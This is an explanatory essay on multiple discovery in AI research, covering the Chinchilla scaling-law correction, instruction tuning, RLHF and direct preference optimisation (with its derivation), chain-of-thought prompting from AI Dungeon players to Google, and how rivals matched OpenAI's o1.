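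Both explanations begin with parameters that OpenAI didn't count, but they differ on how much this matters. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the uncounted parameters, whereas in Porian and colleagues' sequence the uncounted layer accounts for less than half. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that fitted its own scaling laws in 2024, had suggested that differences in training data were responsible. Porian and colleagues ended near 0.5 on both of their datasets, which counts against data as the main cause. But they adopted DeepSeek's approach of fitting power laws for the best batch size and learning rate, and got roughly similar results.

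This is a small case of multiple discovery. The two papers share no authors, and Porian and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published explanation except DeepMind's, so the groups probably worked independently. The puzzle had been public since March 2022, and Pearce and Song's main argument needs little more than algebra and a simulation, so someone could have found the explanation much earlier. Instead, two groups published it in the same month, more than two years later. It still hasn't reached everyone. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes OpenAI's error to extrapolating from the early part of training.

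### Did DeepMind's own numbers hold up?

DeepMind's third method had a fault too. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues partly reconstructed its data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and disputed its confidence intervals. The reported range for its exponent was 0.454 to 0.455, which is too narrow for an estimate from a few hundred noisy training runs. The second method's range was 0.462 to 0.534.

Their corrected constants, which Pearce and Song reproduce, change the exponent from 0.46 to 0.51. For Gopher's budget, the original formula gives an optimal size of about 40 billion parameters, and the corrected one gives about 72 billion. DeepMind had built Chinchilla with 70 billion, following its other two methods. The replication therefore strengthened the main conclusion by correcting a mistake.

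Later tests have also favoured DeepMind's rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the key results hold despite sizeable changes to the underlying data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both formulas to models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict results for models with other ratios. On average, OpenAI's formula explained 50% of the variation and DeepMind's explained 78%. A new formula in *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the two and predicts more accurately than DeepMind's in most of the paper's tests, so the exact form of the law is still unsettled.

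Companies now train models on more than the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind's rule implies. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of answering users. A company that expects heavy use will train a smaller model on far more data, because each answer then costs less.

### What the right exponent was worth

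Suppose a laboratory had found the correct rule in 2020 and told nobody. The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of its savings. With Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00. The cheapest model with the same predicted loss has about 47 billion parameters and 890 billion tokens, and needs half of Gopher's compute. The same calculation for two rivals gives:

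| Model | Compute used, as 6*ND* | Compute needed with the best split | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 61% |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 50% |
| MT-NLG | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 34% |

These figures are approximate. The formula describes DeepMind's models and data, so it fits the other companies' models less well, and DeepMind's original constants would put Gopher's share at about a third instead of a half. But the waste clearly grew with model size. A smaller model would also have saved compute after training, since a model with a sixth of Gopher's parameters needs roughly a sixth of the compute for each word it generates.

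DeepMind published its scaling rule, so rivals could use it at once. OpenAI disclosed less a year later. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that a scaling law fitted to runs with up to 10,000 times less compute accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, but the report gives neither the fitted constants nor the size of the model.

It's unclear how long a laboratory could have kept the correct exponent secret. Any rival with the compute for a few hundred modest training runs could have found it, but only DeepMind published it in the 26 months after OpenAI's paper. That paper gave the wrong exponent, but it may have stopped others from looking by making the question seem settled. Merton thought first publications have this effect.

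## How did several groups arrive at the same ways of fine-tuning language models?

A language model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily do what a user asks. If someone typed "Explain photosynthesis to a child", the original GPT-3 might continue with more requests of the same kind. Researchers addressed this with instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks written as instructions, and preference learning, which trains it on people's choices between answers. Several groups developed instruction tuning within a year, at least partly independently. Three companies built assistants using preference learning in 2022, but their work was not independent, because the same few people had worked on the method at more than one of them.

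### Many tasks, written as instructions

By 2021 researchers had hundreds of public datasets, each for a single task such as translating sentences or judging film reviews. In instruction tuning, researchers rewrite each example as a request in ordinary words, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?", followed by the review and the right answer. They fine-tune a model on a mixture of these tasks, then test it on a kind of task they left out. If the model does well, it has learned something about following instructions in general.

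Two groups published versions of this in April 2021. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) gathered the instructions that researchers had written for paid crowd workers, including definitions, warnings and examples, into a collection called Natural Instructions. *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning* (Zhong, Lee and colleagues, 2021) turned classification tasks into yes-or-no questions.

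In September, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) named the approach instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They applied it to a very large Google model and called the result FLAN. BigScience, an open research collaboration, released T0 in October. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was built. OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022 and gave the details in March in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

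| Version | First public account | Largest model | Training data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | April 2021 | 140 million parameters | 49 of 61 tasks, with crowd workers' instructions | 19% better on unseen tasks than without instructions |
| Meta-tuning | April 2021 | 770 million | 43 datasets, 441 yes-or-no questions | Beat a question-answering model of the same size |
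| FLAN | September 2021 | 137 billion | 62 datasets, minus the kind under test | Beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets |
| T0 | October 2021 | 11 billion | 39 datasets, about eight prompts each | Matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | 175 billion | Human demonstrations and rankings | People preferred its 1.3-billion version to the full GPT-3 |

(The comparisons of FLAN and T0 with GPT-3 gave no model any worked examples in the prompt.)

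The instructions themselves contributed to FLAN's gains. When Wei and colleagues trained the model on inputs and outputs without them, it did substantially worse on unseen tasks. They also found that instruction tuning hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, whereas Webson and colleagues saw gains with only 3 billion. Webson and colleagues suggest that their more varied prompts and a different kind of pre-training explain the difference. A rival who knew only Google's result could reasonably have given up on small models too early.

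### How separate were the groups?

The two April groups share no authors, worked from different material and published about a week apart. Their papers now cite each other, so at least one group presumably added its citation in a revision. This looks like a multiple discovery with a shared source, UnifiedQA, a 2020 system that put 20 question-answering datasets into one format. Its first author, Daniel Khashabi, also worked on Natural Instructions, and the Berkeley group behind meta-tuning used UnifiedQA as its main point of comparison.

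FLAN and T0 are closer to each other. Webson and colleagues call FLAN concurrent and write that it uses "largely the same method". T0 came out six weeks after FLAN, but the project could hardly have collected prompts from 36 contributors in eight countries and trained its models in that time. If Google had kept FLAN secret, the public would still have had an equally ambitious version of the method by mid-October.

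The two teams weren't isolated, though. Google's researchers thanked Ellie Pavlick for comments on their study design partway through the project, and Pavlick wrote a paper on prompts that year with Albert Webson, one of T0's leaders. The T0 team thanked Ruiqi Zhong, the first author of the meta-tuning paper, for early discussions, and started from a published model by Brian Lester, a FLAN author. These links don't show that anyone passed on the central idea, which had been public since April anyway. FLAN and T0 are best described as two attempts to scale up a published idea, as CLIP and ALIGN were.

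### What OpenAI added

OpenAI was ahead of all four academic papers. It began selling a test version of an early InstructGPT in January 2021, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). It trained those first models only on demonstrations, which are examples people wrote of the answers they wanted the model to give. This was already a form of instruction tuning, but it used answers written for the purpose instead of existing datasets.

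For the version in the paper, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts, most of which they made up. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to another 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, and OpenAI used the rankings for the preference learning described below.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the data mattered by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Both models did slightly worse than one trained only on OpenAI's demonstrations, so InstructGPT's further training on rankings can't account for the whole gap. About 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while the academic collections consisted largely of tasks with an answer that a program could check. The test favoured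 InstructGPT because its prompts came from the same service as most of InstructGPT's training prompts, but that service's customers were also the people OpenAI wanted to serve.

OpenAI's silence about its method thus protected the basic idea for about three months, until the April papers. Its customers' prompts and its contractors' answers were much harder for others to obtain. Zhong and colleagues had warned in April 2021 that their method might encourage companies that sell access to language models to collect users' prompts.

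In December 2022 two groups reduced the need for human writing by having a language model invent the instructions. *Unnatural Instructions*, by Or Honovich and colleagues, appeared on 19 December, and *Self-Instruct*, by Yizhong Wang and colleagues, appeared a day later. Honovich's group started with 15 handwritten examples and Wang's with 175 tasks, and each generated tens of thousands of new ones. Honovich's group used an OpenAI model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so its data passed on some of that fine-tuning, whereas Wang's group used the original GPT-3.

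The two papers share a central idea, but they came out one day apart, too close together for one to have copied the other. Both appeared at the same conference, which barred authors from posting preprints in the month before its January deadline, and that rule probably explains the close dates. Wang's co-authors included Khashabi and Swaroop Mishra, who had worked on Natural Instructions, so this was a natural next step for them.

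### Comparisons instead of rewards

OpenAI's use of rankings has a separate and older history. Reinforcement learning needs a number that measures how well the program did, but for many tasks nobody can write a formula for that number. People find it easier to say which of two attempts is better.

Two papers at the same European machine learning conference in September 2011 built on comparisons of this kind. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had a program show its behaviour to an expert, learn a scoring function from the expert's rankings, and use it to propose better behaviour. Weiwei Cheng and colleagues had a program rank the actions available in each situation, using simulations to compare them. The groups had no authors in common, and neither could have read the other's paper in the proceedings before submitting its own. They probably arrived at the general aim independently,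 though their methods were quite different.

In June 2017 Paul Christiano and five colleagues made the approach work with deep networks. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one. A network called the reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained a second network, which controlled the robot or played the game, to get high scores from the first. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

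OpenAI used this method on language models in 2019, to continue texts in a given style and to summarise, and again in 2020, to summarise on a larger scale. It became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022 three companies described assistants trained with it: OpenAI with InstructGPT in January, Anthropic with an unnamed assistant in April, and DeepMind with Sparrow in September.

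A list of companies and dates would suggest three discoveries in eight months, but the author lists show one method spreading with its inventors:

- Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on the 2017 paper at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on it at DeepMind. Both companies therefore had the method from the start.
- Leike later moved to OpenAI and, like Christiano, was an author of the InstructGPT paper.
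- Amodei and Brown left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and both are authors of its 2022 paper. Amanda Askell is an author of both the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's.
- Geoffrey Irving co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on language models, moved to DeepMind, and was a senior author on Sparrow.

Secrecy towards outsiders would not have prevented any of these transfers. If OpenAI and DeepMind had never published the 2017 paper, the people who built all three assistants would still have known how the method worked.

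### Why RLHF is cumbersome

RLHF starts with a model that has already learned from demonstrations. People compare pairs of its answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score *r*. The usual assumption, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is that the probability of a person preferring answer *w* to answer *l* depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(*w* preferred to *l*) = σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

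If the scores are 1.5 and 1.0, the difference is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities fit people's choices.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning procedure, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model could drift into strange text that scores well only because of faults in the reward model. To prevent this, the procedure subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.

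*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) counts four models that PPO has to keep in memory: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates what score to expect. PPO also has many settings that need careful tuning, and the language model has to keep generating new text throughout training, which is slow. A large company had the resources for this, but in early 2023 few university groups did.

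### From the reward to a simple loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to reach the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, follows from RLHF's assumptions in five steps. Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y* for some prompt, and π₀(*y*) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer.

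1. RLHF looks for the model with the highest average value of *r*(*y*) − β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]. The second part is the penalty for drifting, and β sets its strength.
2. Earlier researchers had worked out the exact solution, π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*. The best model takes the reference probabilities and raises those of high-scoring answers. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer.
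3. Solving this equation for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + β log *Z*.
4. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same *Z*, and it cancels.
5. What remains is the probability of a person's choice, written entirely in terms of the two language models. The loss is its negative logarithm:

*L* = −log σ(β · *m*), where *m* = log[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − log[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)].

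The margin *m* measures how much further the model has moved towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer from −44 to −42 and lowered that of the rejected answer from −36 to −39. The changes are 2 and −3, so the margin is 5. With β = 0.1, the probability is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. Before training, the margin was 0, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was about 0.69.

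The gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. Training with it resembles ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples.

They tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The comparison with PPO was weaker on dialogue, because they tried only one PPO model, a public one, and couldn't get it to beat an untuned model. In 2024 Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO did better than DPO in all their tests, so DPO's main advantage is probably its simplicity.

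### Which direct methods are the same idea?

Three simpler alternatives to PPO appeared within seven weeks in 2023. Yuan and colleagues, at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, published RRHF on 11 April. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), at Google, published *SLiC-HF* on 17 May, and DPO followed on 29 May. All three methods train the language model directly on comparisons between answers, but they use different loss functions.

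RRHF computes the average log-probability per token of each answer and penalises the model whenever a worse answer has the higher average. SLiC-HF compares the log-probabilities of the two answers and, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out, requires the preferred one to lead by a chosen margin. Both add an ordinary fine-tuning term that keeps good answers likely. Neither of their ranking terms includes a reference model. For the pair of answers above, with 20 tokens each, the three ranking terms are:

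| Method | What it compares | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Loss for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Log-probability per token | −2.10 | −1.95 | 0.15 |
| SLiC-HF, required lead of 1 | Total log-probability | −42 | −39 | 4 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Change from the reference model | +2 | −3 | 0.47 |

The sizes of these losses aren't comparable, but the methods differ on whether the model has the pair in the right order. The order is still wrong under RRHF and SLiC-HF, because the rejected answer remains more likely, but it is right under DPO, because the model favors the rejected answer less than it did at the start. DPO's loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls faster.

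RRHF and SLiC-HF are nearly the same idea, while DPO shares their aim but reaches it by a different argument. RRHF and SLiC-HF both adapted ranking losses that researchers had applied to text summaries in 2022, so they are another multiple discovery with a recent shared source. Yuan and colleagues also mention a contemporary method from Hanze Dong and colleagues, which fine-tunes on the answers with the highest reward. RRHF removed the reinforcement learning, but in Yuan's experiments it still used a reward model to score the answers. Human judges rated its results about equal to PPO's, with 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses.

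Such a cluster was likely in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT had shown a few months earlier how much people liked a model trained with human feedback. Anthropic and OpenAI had released their comparison data, and small open models were available to train. RRHF and DPO both used Anthropic's data, while SLiC-HF and DPO both used OpenAI's summary data. RRHF and DPO were also submitted to the same conference, whose deadline was in mid-May.

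Gaon An and colleagues had already proposed learning from preferences without a reward model in January 2023, in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. They used a contrastive loss to score a program's behaviour by how well it agreed with people's choices, and worked mainly on simulated control tasks. Despite its similar name, their method does not use the derivation above.

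Two further methods appeared within days of each other in October 2023. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) deals with sequences of actions, such as a robot's movements. It builds on *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), where experiments with human volunteers suggested that people judge a sequence by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best ones available, rather than by the reward it collected. Regret normally takes a lot of computation to estimate, but under a standard assumption about the best behaviour, the log-probability of each action can replace it, which again gives a simple loss on pairs. If the sequence is a single answer and the loss includes a reference model, the formula becomes DPO's. Rafailov and Chelsea Finn co-wrote both this paper and the DPO paper, so it is an extension rather than a second discovery.

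The other method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), came from Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at DeepMind in response to a weakness in DPO. If people always prefer one answer to another, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the model can drift arbitrarily far from the reference model. IPO uses the loss (*m* − 1/(2τ))², which gives the margin a finite target. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the pair in the example would have zero loss.

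| Method | First public version | Relation to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues' method | January 2023 | Same aim, different loss |
| RRHF | April 2023 | Same aim, different loss |
| SLiC-HF | May 2023 | Same aim, nearly the same idea as RRHF |
| Contrastive preference learning | October 2023 | Generalises it, with shared authors |
| IPO | October 2023 | Corrects it, knowing of it |

Several groups wanted to avoid reinforcement learning, but only one is known to have derived DPO's loss. The derivation takes less than a page, and everything it needs had been public since OpenAI applied RLHF to language models in 2019, yet more than three and a half years passed before anyone published it. A company that had found it in 2020 and kept it secret might have been the only one to have it for most of that time, but it would have gained mainly convenience, since PPO could already do the same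 job.

### What developers use now

By 2025 DPO had so many variants that researchers needed a survey to sort them (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Researchers were also applying related methods in new areas. In December, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) built on contrastive preference learning to train programs that must also behave safely.

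Developers of openly released models have mostly combined the methods instead of choosing one. Meta reported in April 2025 that it trained Llama 4 with light instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3, released in November 2025, with instruction tuning and DPO, then with reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program can check. The companies with the strongest models in 2026 don't publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of their preference training still uses a reward model and how much uses a direct loss.

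## Who discovered that language models do better when they write out their steps?

A language model often fails a problem with several steps if it has to answer at once, but solves it if it writes out the steps first. Researchers have trained models to do this since 2017. In July 2020, players of a text game found that a large enough model would write out its steps if given the right prompt, without further training. A Google team measured the effect in January 2022 and made it famous, eight weeks after colleagues at Google published a similar method.

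### Why writing helps

A Transformer passes every token through the same layers, so it does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it produces. In GPT-3 this is about 350 billion operations (two per parameter), whether the token finishes a common phrase or answers a hard sum. A model that answers immediately has to work out any intermediate results in a single pass through its layers. If it writes each result down first, the result becomes part of the text it reads, and later passes can use it.

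*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. One prompt began with a different problem and only its answer. The model copied that format and answered 27, which is wrong. When the prompt also included the working for the first problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the right answer.

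Extra tokens alone were not enough. When Wei and colleagues prompted models to write a row of dots as long as the required equation before answering, the models did no better than when they answered directly. Putting the explanation after the answer didn't help either, so the gain from writing out steps can't come only from reminding the model of relevant facts. Writing just the equation helped with problems of one or two steps, but not much with harder ones, where most of the difficulty is in turning the story into an equation.

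Much stronger models are still limited when they reason without writing out their steps. Woodruff and colleagues estimated in 2026 that frontier models working this way have a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes a person three minutes (listed in *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*).

### Training on worked solutions

In May 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind published about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra questions with written explanations. They trained a network from scratch to write an explanation before choosing an answer. It got 36% of the questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

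Three groups returned to the idea within three months in 2021, this time fine-tuning models already trained on a lot of text. In September, Gabriel Recchia at Cambridge fine-tuned a small open model on 200 worked examples of long division, and it then found the correct remainder more than 80% of the time. In October, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, 8,500 grade-school word problems with written solutions. When they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to write out its working, it solved about 21% of the test problems, compared with 5% when they fine-tuned it to give only the answer.

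At the end of November, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) described in *Show Your Work* how they trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, a model can write that 9 + 7 is 16, put down the 6 and carry the 1, then add 2 + 5 + 1 to get 8. To predict a program's output, it works through the program line by line and records each result. Nye and colleagues reported large gains on tasks from long addition to running arbitrary programs.

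The three groups had no authors in common and started from different problems. Cobbe's group at OpenAI was extending Ling's work to a larger collection and a pre-trained model. Most of the scratchpad team worked at Google, where several of them had found a few months earlier that language models were bad at predicting what programs do. The scratchpad paper came out only about five weeks after Cobbe's, which left little time to copy the idea and run so many experiments. This was probably a case of simultaneous discovery, with Ling's paper as an older public source.

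### Prompting at Google

Collecting thousands of good written solutions is expensive. Wei and colleagues avoided this by putting eight solved problems, with their working, at the start of the prompt. They called the working a chain of thought. They did not change the model's weights, and they used the same eight examples for four of their five collections of word problems.

The largest gains came on the hardest collection, GSM8K. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved about 18% of the problems when the examples in the prompt showed only answers, and 57% when they also showed the steps. The previous record was 55%, which OpenAI had reached by fine-tuning GPT-3 and training a second network to pick the best of many attempted solutions. (Google didn't announce PaLM until April 2022, and its results came in a revision of the January paper.) The gain was tiny or negative on the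 easiest problems, which take a single step.

Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, an earlier Google model, had reached the correct answer, and found that the steps were sound in all but two, which were right by luck. The wording of the examples mattered little. Three of the researchers wrote their own versions of the steps, and every version beat the prompt without steps by a wide margin. So anyone who tried the idea on a large enough model would have had a good chance of noticing the effect, even with a clumsy prompt.

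In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, most of them at the University of Tokyo, removed the examples too. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it again for the final answer. With an OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, this raised the score from 10% to 41% on GSM8K and from 18% to 79% on MultiArith, an easier set of math problems. They were building on the January paper, so this was not an independent discovery.

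### How separate were the two Google papers?

The scratchpad paper by Nye and colleagues reported that models could do multi-step computations with only a few examples in the prompt, before Wei and colleagues published their work on chain-of-thought prompting. The different names can make these look like two discoveries. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Nye and colleagues with proposing scratchpads "through supervised training", and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) credits Wei and colleagues with first proposing chain-of-thought prompting. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) correctly lists scratchpads as used both in supervised training and in prompts with a few examples.

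The two papers also share an author, Maarten Bosma. Wei and colleagues cite the scratchpad paper and thank four more of its authors, Jacob Austin, Henryk Michalewski, Aitor Lewkowycz and Charles Sutton, for discussions. The second project may have begun before those discussions, but it doesn't meet the standard for independent discovery and looks much more like an idea spreading within one company.

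The January paper used ordinary sentences where the scratchpads had mostly recorded computations, extended the method to common-sense questions and planning for robots, and tested models of many sizes. These additions made the method much more widely useful, but they don't make it an independent discovery.

### What the AI Dungeon players found

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model continues the story after each player input. In July 2020 it gave subscribers access to a version of GPT-3, when OpenAI's own service was open only to selected testers. That month, a reader wrote in an email included in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020) that access cost around $6 a week and that players were using custom prompts to question the model about things outside the game.

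According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen's website, GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems, but players and early testers found that month that it could solve them if a character in a fictional dialogue worked through the steps. Gwern was one of those early users and wrote the page later, so posts from the time are better evidence.

One such post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, describes an attempt to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. The player first asked the model how to do this in two steps, and corrected it when it explained the first step badly. He then used one game to pick the next number from the list and a separate game to keep the running total. The model made mistakes, especially with large numbers, but a full run worked after he had it replace two replies that weren't answers. In a post that *‘GPT non-fiction’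 directory* dates to 2020, another user, blixt, recommended having GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

The idea reached a formal paper in February 2021, in Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argued that a well-worded request often helps GPT-3 more than examples do, and suggested "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" as one wording. Fifteen months later, Kojima's group tested that sentence on MultiArith and got 72%, not far below the 79% they got with their own. Early GPT-3 users were sharing such techniques on blogs and social media before the paper came out, so it probably passed on and developed what that community knew. Wei and colleagues cite the paper for a different point, that results vary with the choice of examples.

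| First public account | Who | Trained or prompted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Ling and colleagues | Trained from scratch | 36% on five-choice algebra questions |
| July 2020 | AI Dungeon players | Prompted | GPT-3 solves sums it otherwise fails; no scores |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | Prompted | A general request for steps |
| September 2021 | Recchia | Fine-tuned | Over 80% on remainders |
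| October 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues | Fine-tuned | GSM8K: 21% with steps, 5% without |
| November 2021 | Nye and colleagues | Both | Large gains on addition and running programs |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | Prompted with eight examples | GSM8K: 18% to 57% with PaLM |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues | Prompted with one sentence | GSM8K: 10% to 41% |

### Is it a discovery if nobody measured it?

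The main argument against counting the players as discoverers is that their evidence was selective. They could ask for a new reply whenever they disliked one, and people share their best results. Nobody counted failures, so nobody could say how often the trick worked. The players also did some of the work themselves. The player who summed the list chose how to split the task and carried results between the two games, and a reader who pasted in his opening question got a much less useful reply.

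A single success can still be good evidence. A model that guesses a four-digit product at random will almost never be right, so even a few correct answers with correct working show that it can sometimes do the calculation. The players also publicly described what they had done, and others could try it for a few dollars. Gwern treats the later academic papers as rediscoveries.

The players deserve credit for the idea that GPT-3 does better at arithmetic if a prompt leads it through the steps. Wei and colleagues did something different and more useful when they measured how large the gain is, which problems show it and how big the model has to be. The discovery dates from 2020 if the idea is enough, or from late 2021 if it had to be measured. The headline of an April 2026 article in *The Atlantic*, "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning", gives the players too much credit. Ling's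 group had trained a network to write out its reasoning three years before them, and the models that now reason at length without being asked depend on reinforcement learning that no player could have done. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* traces those models to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

The idea matters more to a rival than the measurement, because a laboratory that had read the players' posts and had a large model could have run the tests in days. Yet the chain-of-thought paper came eighteen months after those posts, though the idea was public the whole time. Perhaps researchers didn't read game forums, or didn't believe what they read there. As with diffusion models, neglect kept rivals from using the idea even though it was never secret.

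### Why nobody saw it before 2020

The prompting effect depends heavily on model size. Wei and colleagues tried models with between 350 million and 540 billion parameters and found gains only once models reached around 100 billion. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly.

Gwern offers a simple explanation. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and one mistake spoils the answer, it gets all five steps of a solution right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 99% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time, so a small improvement in each step produces a large improvement in the whole solution. A model that is right only half the time on each step would get 3% of its solutions right and gain little from writing out the steps. This calculation is crude, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can sometimes correct itself, but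 it fits the pattern.

Before GPT-3, the largest ordinary language model anyone had announced had 17 billion parameters. Researchers who tried the same prompts in 2019 would probably have seen nonsense and given up. OpenAI announced GPT-3 at the end of May 2020. Players had found the effect by the end of July, within weeks of getting access, which is about as soon as it could have been found.

The size limit applied only to prompting. Recchia's model had about 125 million parameters and Cobbe's comparison used one with 6 billion, and fine-tuning enabled both to benefit from writing out steps. At any time after 2017, a group without a giant model could have discovered that training a model to write out its steps helps, as Ling's group did.

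OpenAI and AI Dungeon sold access to GPT-3, so many more people could look for ways to prompt it to write out its steps than could train a model of that size. A laboratory can hide how it trained a model, but its customers may still discover what the model can do. OpenAI could have kept chain-of-thought prompting secret only by keeping GPT-3 off the market, or by finding the technique first and stopping the model from responding to it.

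## How did rivals match OpenAI's o1 when its method was unpublished?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI published the model's scores but not its training method. Ten weeks later a Chinese rival put a similar model online, and in January 2025 two companies explained how they had roughly matched o1 in mathematics. This is the best-documented case in AI of a company announcing a result while withholding the method.

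### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 had learned to use its chain of thought through large-scale reinforcement learning. It included two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Accuracy rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning in one graph and with the compute spent on answering, called test-time compute, in the other. Both compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, so readers could see that multiplying the compute kept improving accuracy, but not how much compute OpenAI had used.

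GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model, solved 9% of the 2024 AIME problems in a single attempt. o1-preview, the version of o1 that customers could use immediately, solved 45%. The full o1, which customers didn't get until December, solved 74%.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's learning algorithm, training problems, underlying model or amount of compute. It published a few complete chains of thought as examples, but showed customers only summaries. Its stated reasons for hiding the full chains from customers included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning.

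Outsiders began to reconstruct the method straight away. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* and *o1 a technical primer* both start from the sentence about reinforcement learning in OpenAI's announcement. The primer concludes that training teaches o1 to search within its own chain of thought, rather than use a separate search program. Rivals soon showed that a model trained this way could reach o1's scores in mathematics, whether or not OpenAI had used exactly the same method.

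### Two ways to spend more computation on an answer

One way is to make many attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But something has to pick out a correct one. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when OpenAI selected the submissions using tests and a learned scoring function, and would have scored 156 if they had been selected at random.

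If no test is available, the program can take the most common answer. This fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9% to 13%.

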